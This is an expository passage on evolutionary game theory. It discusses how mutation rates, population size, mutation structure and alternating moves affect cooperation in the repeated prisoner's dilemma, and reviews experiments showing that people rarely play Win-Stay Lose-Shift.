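If players change strategy only by mutation, a third of them use each strategy, and they cooperate in 57% of rounds. In this mixture, ALLD earns an average of 0.37, GTFT 0.18 and ALLC −0.03. Once selection has some influence, ALLD therefore spreads at the expense of the other two, and cooperation falls below 57%. ALLC declines most, which leaves ALLD with fewer players to exploit.

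At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most players use GTFT, and they cooperate about 90% of the time. At rates below about 0.4%, nearly everyone uses ALLD nearly all the time.

One reason for the difference is that frequent mutation helps GTFT replace ALLD. If only these two strategies are present, GTFT earns more than ALLD once it makes up 26% of the population. With rare mutations, a single GTFT mutant has to reach that share by luck. The fixation formula for this imitation process gives it about a one in 225,000 chance of taking over.

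At a mutation rate of 3%, by contrast, one new GTFT player appears in each generation on average. GTFT players earn only 0.07 less per round than the defectors, so imitation removes only about a third of them per generation. About three are therefore present at any time. Their number must still rise past 26 by chance, but this becomes much more likely.

Frequent mutation also protects a GTFT population from drifting to ALLC. This drift matters because once ALLC makes up more than 22% of the population, a defector earns more than everyone else. If mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, ALLC players lose 0.7 per round against each of them, while GTFT players lose only 0.07. With 2% defectors, GTFT players therefore earn about 0.013 more per round than ALLC players. Imitation then reduces the number of ALLC players by about 6% per generation, which is a strong effect compared with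 chance in a population of 100.

The defectors do not take over, because they earn only 0.1 from GTFT players, who earn 0.3 from each other. They harm all the players they meet, but ALLC players most.

When Tkadlec and colleagues removed ALLC, both the valley and the hump disappeared. Without ALLC, cooperation becomes more common as mutation becomes rarer, provided GTFT is strict enough to prevail over ALLD. The hump therefore depends on ALLC, but not on mutants being equally likely to use each strategy, since it also appeared when half of all mutants used ALLD.

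### Variation that players do not pass on

GTFT earns more than ALLC whenever some other players defect, even temporarily. Tkadlec and colleagues therefore tested whether variation has to be inherited to help cooperation. In each game, players usually used their own strategy, but with some probability they used a random reactive strategy instead. Imitators copied a player's own strategy, not the random one.

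The valley and the hump appeared again as this probability varied, even when inherited mutations were very rare, but the hump was lower, particularly at low benefit-to-cost ratios. In the three-strategy model, uninherited variation led to high cooperation at b/c = 1.67, but at b/c = 1.43 it never raised the cooperation rate above one half.

This difference makes sense if temporary variation has only some of mutation's effects. It gives reciprocators an advantage over unconditional cooperators, but it does not give a population of defectors any GTFT players to imitate. Introducing those players matters more at lower ratios, because GTFT then needs a larger share of the population before it can spread.

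### Larger populations

Nowak extended these simulations to populations of up to 100,000. Comparing every player with every other would have taken too long, so each player chose one partner per generation, and players compared the payoffs from the few games they had played. Letting them choose up to 100 partners made no noticeable difference.

With two rounds of memory and a b/c of 1.05, the median cooperation rate was about 54% in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. With one round of memory, cooperation remained high in populations of 1,000 and 10,000 down to a b/c of about 1.003, where cooperating costs 0.997 to provide a benefit of 1. Cooperation cannot evolve at a ratio of exactly one because it creates no surplus, and the closer the ratio is to one, the larger the population has to be for cooperation to evolve.

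This reverses the effect of population size. With rare mutations and a fixed GTFT strategy, a larger population spends more of its time playing ALLD, whereas with frequent mutations it spends more of its time cooperating.

Nowak measured how long populations stayed in each state at high costs. More frequent mutation shortened the periods of defection in populations of every size, because strategies like TFT appeared sooner. In populations of 100, it also shortened the periods of cooperation. In populations of 500 or 1,000, the periods of cooperation stayed about as long or grew longer, until mutation became so frequent that it overwhelmed selection. The protection against drift towards ALLC therefore seems much more effective in large populations, at least when the ratio is close to one.

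Cooperation prevailed over a wide but limited range of mutation rates. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population cooperated nearly all the time at rates between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01%, it spent more time defecting than cooperating, and above 5%, it was nearly always somewhere between cooperation and defection.

### Which mutants appear

Nowak's results also depend on how mutant strategies were generated. When a player mutated, each probability in its new strategy had a one-in-three chance of being almost exactly 0, a one-in-three chance of being almost exactly 1, and otherwise took a random value in between. At least one memory-one mutant in 81 is therefore as close to TFT as the model allows. If every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, only one mutant in 100 million would have all four probabilities within 0.01 of TFT's.

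Drawing all values with equal probability made cooperation much less common. For players with one round of memory, using only the extreme values did not work well either. That restriction leaves sixteen strategies, which include TFT and WSLS but not GTFT. With two rounds of memory, the extreme values were enough.

Tkadlec and colleagues did draw all values with equal probability, so their results do not depend on this bias. But they assumed that a mutant is equally likely to have any strategy, however different it is from the player's previous one. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, questioned this assumption. People may prefer to try something similar to what they already do, and a genetic mutation may be able to produce only a few of the possible strategies.

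They compared two patterns of mutation among the eight deterministic reactive strategies, in long games that eventually end. We can write each strategy as three letters: its opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. TFT is CCD, ALLC is CCC and ALLD is DDD. In one pattern, a strategy could mutate into any of the other seven. In the other, a mutation changed only one letter, so each strategy could mutate into three others.

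When all mutations were equally likely, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When mutations changed one letter at a time, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection strength, and the population spent less time cooperating. TFT is two changes away from ALLD but only one from ALLC, so a single mutation can no longer turn an ALLD player into a TFT player, though it can still turn a TFT player into an ALLC player.

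The two-strategy population in the first section's example cooperates one eleventh of the time, but it would cooperate half the time if cooperative mutants appeared ten times as often as ALLD mutants. García and Traulsen point out that a sufficiently uneven supply of mutants can outweigh any payoff disadvantage, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. But in larger populations the supply has to be far more uneven.

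García and Traulsen mainly analysed rare mutations, so they did not test the hump directly. But in simulations with a higher mutation rate, the pattern of mutation still affected which strategies were common. Nowak also cites work by Stewart and Plotkin in which small changes to memory-one strategies made mutual cooperation harder to evolve than large changes did.

The hump would probably shrink if mutants resembled the players they come from. Defectors would produce mostly other defectors, so GTFT would take longer to become common. GTFT players would produce mostly slightly stricter or more lenient versions of themselves, and few of the defectors that keep ALLC in check.

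A different model suggests that mutation can support cooperation even when very few kinds of mutation are possible. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) studied ALLD, ALLC and TFT in an infinitely large population with Axelrod's payoffs, which do not correspond to any value of b/c. TFT players paid a small cost for tracking the other player's moves. Without mutation, ALLC displaced TFT, and then ALLD took over.

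Toupo and colleagues then allowed just one strategy to mutate into one other. Each of the six possible mutations led to a lasting cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, with substantial cooperation, for some combinations of mutation rate and tracking cost. This happened even when the only mutation turned TFT players into ALLC players, which might seem to help only defectors. In that case, however, a population that started with enough defectors could still end up at ALLD, and nearly every population did if mutation was too frequent or TFT too costly.

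All these models assume that reciprocity is available as a ready-made strategy. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* examined robots that had to evolve it. When the experimenters added an average of one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations and the robots helped each other a good deal. When they added none, reciprocity never arose, and the vast majority of robots were plain defectors. A high mutation rate may therefore do little to increase cooperation if reciprocity requires several changes at once.

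### How often people try something new

Tkadlec and colleagues justify their high mutation rates partly by citing experiments with people. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 students into groups of 16 who played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds. In each round, each student chose one move and played it against four neighbours. Each game paid €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating against a defector. This is a donation game with b/c = 3, plus a fixed payment of €0.10.

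In the 15 groups in which students kept the same neighbours, 38% of choices at the start did not match the move of the most successful player among the student and their neighbours. This share fell by about 4% per round, which would bring it to about 15% by the last round. Traulsen and colleagues also looked at students whose four neighbours had all made the same move as they had, so they had no different move to imitate. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. The first figure is less certain because it comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for the second.

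*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) compared these groups with the 10 groups whose neighbours changed every round. Spontaneous switching declined over time in both sets of groups but remained substantial, and it did not differ significantly between them.

These rates measure switches between cooperation and defection, not between strategies for a repeated game, so they may not measure mutation. If they do, they are far too high for the assumption of rare mutations. Someone who defects, sees all four neighbours defect and then cooperates may be experimenting, or may be following WSLS, which requires that change after mutual defection. Grujić and colleagues found that a student's chance of cooperating depended on the student's own last move and the number of neighbours who had cooperated, so at least some of the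 switching may come from a stable rule.

Even if all the switching were experimentation, it would not show that people explore at the rates that favour cooperation. They switched at rates of 25% or more, well above the 1% to 5% that worked best in the simulations of 100 players. If people replaced their whole strategy that often, most of them would probably defect. They may well change their strategies much less often than their moves, but researchers would have to identify the strategies themselves to find out.

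## What happens to the bounds when players take turns?

The thresholds so far assume that both players move at the same time, but many favours are not exchanged that way. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, give the example of vampire bats, which donate blood to one another at different times. In the alternating game, one player chooses whether to pay c to give the other b, then the other sees this choice and makes their own, and so on. A memory-one player still responds to each player's most recent move. If players make errors, GTFT has the same stability threshold as in the simultaneous game, but WSLS cannot resist ALLD in a long game, however large the benefit.

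### One slip between two WSLS players

Suppose Anna and Ben play WSLS with b = 3 and c = 1, as in the earlier ten-round example, but Anna now moves first in each round. She again defects by mistake in round 4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's move | C | C | C | D (error) | C | D | D | C | D | D | |
| Ben's move | C | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | |
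| Anna's payoff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben's payoff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 10 |

After the slip, Ben's last move was C and Anna's was D, so he defects. Anna now compares her D with Ben's D and cooperates. Ben compares his D with her C and defects. From the slip onwards, the moves repeat in the order defect, defect, cooperate, so each player cooperates on one turn in three. Anna and Ben earn 10 each, compared with 19 and 15 when they moved simultaneously.

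Anna and Ben can't recover the way simultaneous players do, because they never compare the same two moves. By the time one of them compares their latest moves, the other has moved again.

Only a particular slip ends the cycle. Once in every three moves, a player who defected last time has just received cooperation and intends to defect again. If that player cooperates by mistake, the last two moves are both C and cooperation resumes. A slip at either of the other two points only shifts the cycle. Since any slip can start the cycle but only one in three can end it, the cycle lasts three times as long as cooperation does. At ε = 0.01, the players cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then spend about 150 in the cycle. Over a long game, they cooperate in a share

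1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

of their moves, however rare errors are, so each earns (b − c)/2 per round.

Against ALLD, WSLS cooperates on every other turn, just as it does when moves are simultaneous. With rare errors, ALLD therefore earns b/2 per round, which is c/2 more than the WSLS residents earn from each other. Raising b increases both payoffs equally, so ALLD keeps this advantage however large b is.

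Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the payoffs for games of 100 rounds with b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 5%. Two WSLS players earned 106.5 each, while ALLD earned 144.9 against WSLS. The WSLS players earned slightly more than 100 because they cooperated until the first error. Because of this early cooperation, a large enough benefit can still protect WSLS in a game of limited length. The payoffs imply that b/c would have to be about 15 in these games, and a similar calculation gives about 4 if the error rate is 1%.

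Without errors, the bound on b/c is still two. If Ben plays WSLS, Anna has to defect twice to exploit him and then restore cooperation, because he cooperates again only after they have both defected. She saves 2c and loses b once, so she gains nothing if b is at least 2c.

### Why reactive strategies are unaffected

A reactive player looks only at the other player's last move, so it makes no difference whether that move came in the previous round or a moment ago. The long-run cooperation rates of two reactive players satisfy the same two equations as in the simultaneous game, so their payoffs are also the same. Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, noted this and added that the sequence of moves can differ. After a slip, two TFT players take turns defecting in the simultaneous game, but in the alternating game both defect on every turn until someone slips again.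 In both games, they cooperate half the time in the long run.

GTFT therefore still resists ALLD if b/c is above 1/(1 − q), and a longer memory still gives a mutant no advantage. The evolutionary thresholds of 3.41 and 4.4 that LaPorte and Nowak found for reactive strategies also hold when players take turns, because their evolutionary process uses only long-run payoffs.

In a game that may end after each round, the order of moves makes a small difference. The player who moves first gets the other's response before the game can end, so GTFT deters that player from defecting if b/c is above 1/(1 − q). The player who moves second has to wait until the next round for a response, so deterring that player requires b/c above 1/(δ(1 − q)), as in the simultaneous game.

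### Forgiver

Changing one entry of WSLS is enough to let players restore cooperation after a slip. The resulting strategy, (1, 0, 1, 1), is called Forgiver or firm-but-fair, and it cooperates after defecting against a cooperator. If Anna slips, Ben defects and Anna then cooperates, as under WSLS. But Ben now cooperates in return, and mutual cooperation resumes.

This change would be harmful if players moved simultaneously. After a slip, two Forgiver players would take turns defecting, like TFT players, until another slip. They would cooperate three quarters of the time overall and earn 3(b − c)/4, which exceeds ALLD's b/2 only if b/c is above three. The table compares the ratios needed to resist ALLD in endless games with very rare errors.

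| Strategy | Simultaneous moves | Alternating moves |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS, (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | no ratio |
| Forgiver, (1, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| GTFT, (1, q, 1, q) | 1/(1 − q) | 1/(1 − q) |

For any error rate below one half, Zagorsky and colleagues showed that ALLD cannot invade Forgiver in the alternating game if

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

This is 2.05 at ε = 0.01 and 2.28 at ε = 0.05. Their players do not notice their own slips, so recovery takes one more defection than in the example above.

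They then had Forgiver compete against 25 other deterministic strategies, including ALLD, ALLC, TFT, WSLS and Grim. These were all the strategies that need at most two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The population was infinitely large, and strategies grew or shrank according to their payoffs. The next table shows where 10,000 random starting mixtures ended up, with games of 100 rounds and a 5% error rate.

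| b/c | ALLD | Grim | Mixture that includes Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

A few populations settled on a mixture in which the most common strategy was a version of Forgiver that opens with defection. In simulations with mutation, populations moved from ALLD to Grim, but the Grim equilibrium and the main Forgiver mixture remained stable.

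At b/c = 3, Forgiver made up 82.6% of the cooperative mixture. Over 100 rounds, two Forgiver players earn 174.8 each, but ALLC earns 177.2 and TFT 178.1 against Forgiver, so Forgiver cannot keep either out. However, TFT does badly against itself, and a few WSLS players persist by exploiting ALLC, which limits how common ALLC becomes. At b/c = 2, the mixture consisted of Forgiver, TFT and Grim. This fits the formula, since a ratio of 2 is too low for Forgiver to resist ALLD alone at this error rate.

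The percentages give the share of starting mixtures that lead to cooperation. They do not provide an evolutionary threshold comparable with those in earlier sections, because they do not measure how much time a finite population would spend cooperating.

### Which strategies can sustain cooperation?

Park and colleagues identified all the memory-one strategies that can sustain full cooperation in an endless alternating game. Their analysis also explains what is wrong with WSLS. Suppose it is Ben's turn. Anna's next move will depend on her own last move and the move Ben is about to make, but not on his previous move. His best choice therefore depends only on what she did last.

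They proved that when players take turns, unlike in the simultaneous game, a player facing a memory-one opponent can always switch to some reactive strategy without changing either player's payoff. To check whether a memory-one strategy is a best reply to itself, it is enough to compare its payoff against itself with what ALLD, ALLC, TFT and the reverse of TFT would earn against it.

WSLS cooperates after mutual cooperation but defects after exploiting a cooperator, although the player faces the same prospects in both cases. One of the two choices must therefore be wrong unless cooperating and defecting are equally good. In a game without errors, two cooperating WSLS players never reach the second case, so the flaw doesn't lower their payoffs. The conditions for a cooperative equilibrium are then exactly those that Akin found for simultaneous games, and both WSLS and Forgiver meet them if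 b/c is at least two. When players make errors, they eventually reach every situation, and the flaw does lower their payoffs.

When players make errors, a stable cooperative strategy must always cooperate after the other player cooperates, even if it has just defected itself. After the other player defects, cooperating and defecting must be equally good. If cooperating were better, the best reply would be ALLC, which defectors can exploit. If defecting were better, the best reply would be TFT, and TFT players cooperate with each other only half the time.

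This leaves a single line of strategies. At one end is GTFT with its forgiveness at the limit. At the other is stochastic firm-but-fair, (1, 0, 1, x), which never cooperates immediately after being exploited, and cooperates after mutual defection with probability

x = ((1 − 2ε)b − c)/((1 − 2ε)(b + εc)).

When errors are rare, x is close to 1 − c/b, which is two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. ALLD then earns 1.2 per round against stochastic firm-but-fair, whose players earn about 2 from each other. Against GTFT at its limit, ALLD earns about 2, as much as GTFT players earn from each other.

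These strategies exist if ε is below (1 − c/b)/2, or equivalently if

b/c > 1/(1 − 2ε).

The bound is 1.02 at ε = 0.01, the same as for the strictest GTFT. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium at almost any ratio above one, although no deterministic memory-one strategy can sustain it.

Against any strategy on the line, a player does equally well by cooperating or defecting after a defection, so any mutant that always returns cooperation earns as much as the residents. ALLC and TFT can therefore both spread by chance, and if ALLC spreads, ALLD can invade. In the simultaneous game, WSLS prevents this by exploiting ALLC, but no cooperative memory-one strategy can prevent it in the alternating game.

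The line also accounts for earlier simulations. Sigmund and Nowak reported a trend towards GTFT in the alternating game. According to Park and colleagues, those simulations and others that Frean published in 1994 often led to strategies much like stochastic firm-but-fair, in which players cooperated at random after mutual defection and otherwise acted deterministically.

### How much cooperation evolves?

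Park and colleagues compared the two games in simulations of 100 players with rare mutations. Each simulation began with defectors and introduced at least ten million random memory-one mutants. At b/c = 3 and an error rate of 2%, cooperative players in the alternating game nearly always returned cooperation and cooperated about two thirds of the time after mutual defection, as the theory predicts.

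Without errors, players cooperated almost equally often in the two games, whatever the benefit, population size, selection strength or mutation rate. With 2% errors, they cooperated less in the alternating game. The gap was widest at intermediate benefits and error rates, because cooperation evolved in neither game when benefits were small and errors were frequent, and in both when benefits were large and errors were rare.

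The difference in cooperation between the two games was smaller than one might expect from the loss of WSLS, because cooperation also depends on how quickly cooperative strategies return after others replace them. When mutants differed only slightly from their predecessors, stability mattered less and the two games became more alike.

The results were similar in games of 25 rounds on average, but cooperation was unlikely to evolve in games of fewer than ten. It was also less likely when the players moved in an irregular order than when they strictly alternated.

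Sigmund and Nowak reported that win-stay, lose-shift strategies can succeed in the alternating game only if players remember more of the past. Park and colleagues examined deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory. Many of these were evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game, including several highly cooperative ones, but only ALLD was stable over a wide range of conditions in the alternating game. Even so, populations whose players remembered two rounds cooperated about equally often in both games.

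Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, conjecture that, for populations that evolve in small steps, the simultaneous and alternating games become more alike as players remember more rounds, because the other player's latest move becomes a smaller part of what each player knows. With one round of memory, they found that two quantities stay constant as such a population evolves, whatever the payoffs, so its starting point limits how it can evolve.

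Turn-taking populations cooperate little when b/c is low, even without errors. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, simulated 50 memory-one players with rare mutations and no errors. The players cooperated 28% of the time when b/c was 2 and 13% when it was 1.5. A ratio of 2 is therefore too low for cooperation to prevail, even though WSLS is already an equilibrium in this game at that ratio.

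Cooperation rose to 48% when the benefit depended on the players' moves. The benefit was 2 after mutual cooperation and 1.5 whenever the last move was a defection. If a player cooperated after the other had defected, the benefit returned to 2 half the time. Players cooperated more than they did with a fixed benefit of 2, even though the benefit never exceeded 2.

With these changing benefits, Sun and colleagues found that turn-taking usually led to less cooperation than simultaneous moves, even without errors. Park and colleagues found the two nearly equal, but they used fixed benefits, so the results do not conflict.

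In the changing game, a defector saves c but reduces the benefit of the other player's next act of cooperation. If that benefit falls by at least c, a player gains nothing by defecting, even against ALLC. Any strategy that continues mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, whether or not it retaliates.

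## Do people play Win-Stay Lose-Shift when the ratio exceeds two?

In laboratory experiments, hardly anyone plays WSLS, even at benefit-to-cost ratios where a population of WSLS players would be stable. WSLS requires cooperating after mutual defection, and people rarely do that. They cooperate more when cooperation is more valuable, but they sustain it with other strategies.

### Four ratios, with errors

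Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran the most direct test, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated donation games. Each round led to another with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments a computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew both probabilities. They saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. They played about ten games, which lasted eight rounds on average, and changed partners after each game.

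At δ = 7/8, WSLS can be an equilibrium only if the ratio is at least 1 + 8/7, or about 2.14, when nobody makes errors. An error rate of one in eight raises this minimum to 3.03. Fudenberg and colleagues tested ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, so WSLS could be an equilibrium only at 4. At 2 and 2.5, only strategies with at least two rounds of memory could sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and at 1.5 no strategy could. The table shows how people played in their last four games.

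| b/c | Can WSLS be an equilibrium? | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds | Share playing WSLS | Share playing ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 54% | 32% | 0% | 29% |
| 2 | No | 75% | 49% | 0% | 17% |
| 2.5 | No | 79% | 61% | 0% | 14% |
| 4 | Yes | 76% | 59% | 0% | 23% |

To estimate the shares, Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 strategies and assumed each player followed one of them, with occasional mistakes. They calculated which mix of strategies made the observed moves most likely. In tests on simulated data, this method could miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players used, so it may have missed a few WSLS players.

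Cooperation rose most as the ratio increased from 1.5 to 2. It did not rise between 2.5 and 4, the range in which WSLS becomes stable. Evolutionary models in which players remember one round had predicted defection at ratios of 2 and 2.5, and WSLS at 4.

WSLS was also rare when errors were less frequent. At a ratio of 4, people cooperated 82% of the time when the error rate was one in sixteen, and 78% of the time when there were no errors. The bounds for WSLS at these error rates are 2.49 and 2.14, far below 4, but its estimated shares were only 2% and 0%. A version of WSLS that punishes for two rounds never had a share above 3%.

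When there were errors, most cooperative players instead waited for a second or third defection before retaliating. At ratios of 2 and above, players whose partner had just defected for the first time kept cooperating about two thirds of the time. GTFT players in these games could safely forgive only 24% of defections at a ratio of 2, 39% at 2.5 and 62% at 4. People could safely be more lenient towards a first defection because they remembered it and could retaliate after the next one. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted GTFT to the data and concluded that most of the leniency came from longer memory, not from forgiving at random.

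The most common cooperative strategy at a ratio of 4 was tit-for-two-tats, with a share of 20%. Players could have exploited it by alternating between cooperation and defection, but almost nobody did.

### Games without errors

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave their 266 students more time to learn, with each playing between 23 and 77 repeated games. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48, and δ was either 1/2 or 3/4.

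These payoffs, like Axelrod's, do not correspond to any benefit-to-cost ratio, but we can still use the general condition for WSLS that δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − P).

| R | δ needed for WSLS | Actual δ | Can WSLS be an equilibrium? | Cooperation | WSLS | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 0.5 | No | 10% | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| 32 | 2.57 | 0.75 | No | 20% | 0% | 35% | 65% |
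| 40 | 0.67 | 0.5 | No | 18% | 0% | 10% | 78% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.75 | Yes | 59% | 0% | 33% | 11% |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.5 | Yes | 35% | 2% | 38% | 53% |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.75 | Yes | 76% | 0% | 56% | 0% |

The cooperation rates cover all games, and the strategy shares cover games late in each session. The remaining players mostly used ALLC, Grim or a strategy that defects for two rounds after a defection and then cooperates again.

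Cooperation was highest in the three treatments where WSLS could be an equilibrium, but the estimated strategies rule out WSLS as the cause. In all three, Grim is also risk-dominant over ALLD, meaning that it does better than ALLD against an even mix of the two. Dal Bó and Fréchette had set out to test this condition.

In the donation game, Grim is risk-dominant over ALLD if (b − c)/(1 − δ) − c > b, which simplifies to

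b/c > 2/δ − 1.

At δ = 0.75, this ratio is 1.67, while WSLS needs 2.33. Fudenberg and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment by Dreber and others, in which people played donation games with this δ and no errors. When b/c was 1.5, 64% of players used ALLD and 15% used TFT. When it was 2, only 30% used ALLD and 40% used TFT. Many people therefore reciprocated at a ratio too low for WSLS.

Strategies are harder to identify in games without errors. If two players cooperate in every round, each could be using WSLS, TFT, Grim or ALLC. This matters most when cooperation is common, which is also when WSLS could be an equilibrium. The experiment with errors is therefore stronger evidence against WSLS, because errors show how players respond to defection.

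### How to recognise a WSLS player

One well-known experiment seemed to find many WSLS players. *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wedekind and Milinski, 1996) compared WSLS with GTFT as descriptions of how people play. The players were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who played for money and did not know the theory. According to the evolution website Frozen Evolution, most students used strategies similar to one of the two, but theirs were more complicated, drew on several earlier rounds and earned more.

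This experiment measured how players responded to particular outcomes instead of fitting whole strategies. The next table shows why the choice of outcome matters. It gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome, written with the player's own move first. The last row is a rounded average from *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser 2013), which re-analysed about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments.

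| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People, on average | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Fudenberg and colleagues think that Wedekind and Milinski's students played something closer to Grim than to WSLS. The students rarely cooperated after they had exploited a cooperator (DC), which Wedekind and Milinski took as evidence for WSLS, but Grim players also defect in that situation. The two strategies differ after mutual defection, when WSLS players cooperate and Grim players defect, and the students rarely cooperated then either.

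Breitmoser's averages support the same conclusion. He calls the pattern "Semi-Grim" because players rarely return to cooperation after mutual defection but sometimes do after only one of them has defected. Semi-Grim is not a reactive strategy either, because people's response to the other player's cooperation depends on what they did themselves. They cooperate 90% of the time if they had also cooperated, but only 30% of the time if they had defected.

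WSLS meets its stability condition by a clear margin in six of the 18 treatments he studied. In those six, people cooperated after mutual defection between 0.6% and 10% of the time. Even if all of that cooperation came from committed WSLS players, they would have made up at most about a tenth of the people observed after mutual defection. The highest rates, about 12%, came from two treatments where WSLS is not an equilibrium.

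Researchers can also ask people to state a plan before they play. Breitmoser cites a 2012 experiment by Bruttel and Kamecke that compared ordinary play with two ways of eliciting plans. People cooperated most after mutual cooperation and least after mutual defection, and when only one player had cooperated, it made little difference which one. Fudenberg and colleagues avoided eliciting plans because a plan based on one round leaves out the longer memory that many players use, while there are too many possible two-round plans to show players all of them.

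More recent work adds to the evidence for the semi-grim pattern. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) re-analysed 12 experiments and found three types of player. Defectors nearly always defect. Cautious and strong cooperators both play semi-grim strategies, but strong cooperators are more likely to cooperate in the first round. The abstract of the published version (University of Bonn, 2026) adds that changing the game mainly changes how many players belong to each type. Cooperators' responses after the first round hardly depend on the expected payoffs.

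If so, raising b/c above the bound for WSLS would turn some defectors into cooperators, but we would not expect people to switch to WSLS. The new cooperators would still defect after mutual defection.

Breitmoser and Fudenberg's group describe cooperative players differently, though neither description suggests that many of them use WSLS. In Breitmoser's account, they remember one round and choose at random if only one player cooperated in it. In the account by Fudenberg's group, they follow fixed rules with longer memories. Differences between the games may explain part of the disagreement. Breitmoser used only treatments without added errors, and in their own treatment without errors, Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant sign that players responded to what their partner had done two rounds earlier.

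### Why a stable strategy can go unused

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found across many experiments that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, conclude that theory describes well when people cooperate, but has difficulty predicting which strategies they use in games without a known last round.

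People may avoid WSLS partly because it earns little against the strategies others actually use. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that at a ratio of 4, it would have earned about 15% less than tit-for-two-tats, the best of the strategies in use. At a ratio of 2, it would have earned 30% less than the best. Almost a quarter of players used ALLD at a ratio of 4, and WSLS cooperates with them every other round. Avoiding WSLS was therefore sensible, even though WSLS would have been a best reply to itself.

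People may also find it counterintuitive to cooperate just after both players have defected, as Win-Stay Lose-Shift requires. Fudenberg and colleagues expected most people to feel this way before the experiment was run.

In the laboratory, however, players do not always abandon strategies that earn little. At a ratio of 4, 23% of players used ALLD, although it would have earned even less than WSLS. Many of these players almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more. A session of about ten games may be too short to show which strategies would last.

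Dal Bó and Fréchette's players had more experience and still did not adopt WSLS. The researchers also used a learning model to project play over 1,000 games, but the model included only ALLD and TFT, so the projection cannot show whether WSLS would eventually spread. In evolutionary simulations, WSLS can take thousands of generations to spread.

The experiments therefore count against WSLS as a description of how people play, but they do not contradict its stability threshold. Above the threshold, WSLS can last once it is common, but people will not necessarily choose it. To test the threshold, researchers would have to place people among WSLS players and see whether they learn that defecting does not increase their payoff. They could do this with computerised opponents, which Rossetti and Hilbe recommend for studying responses to particular strategies.
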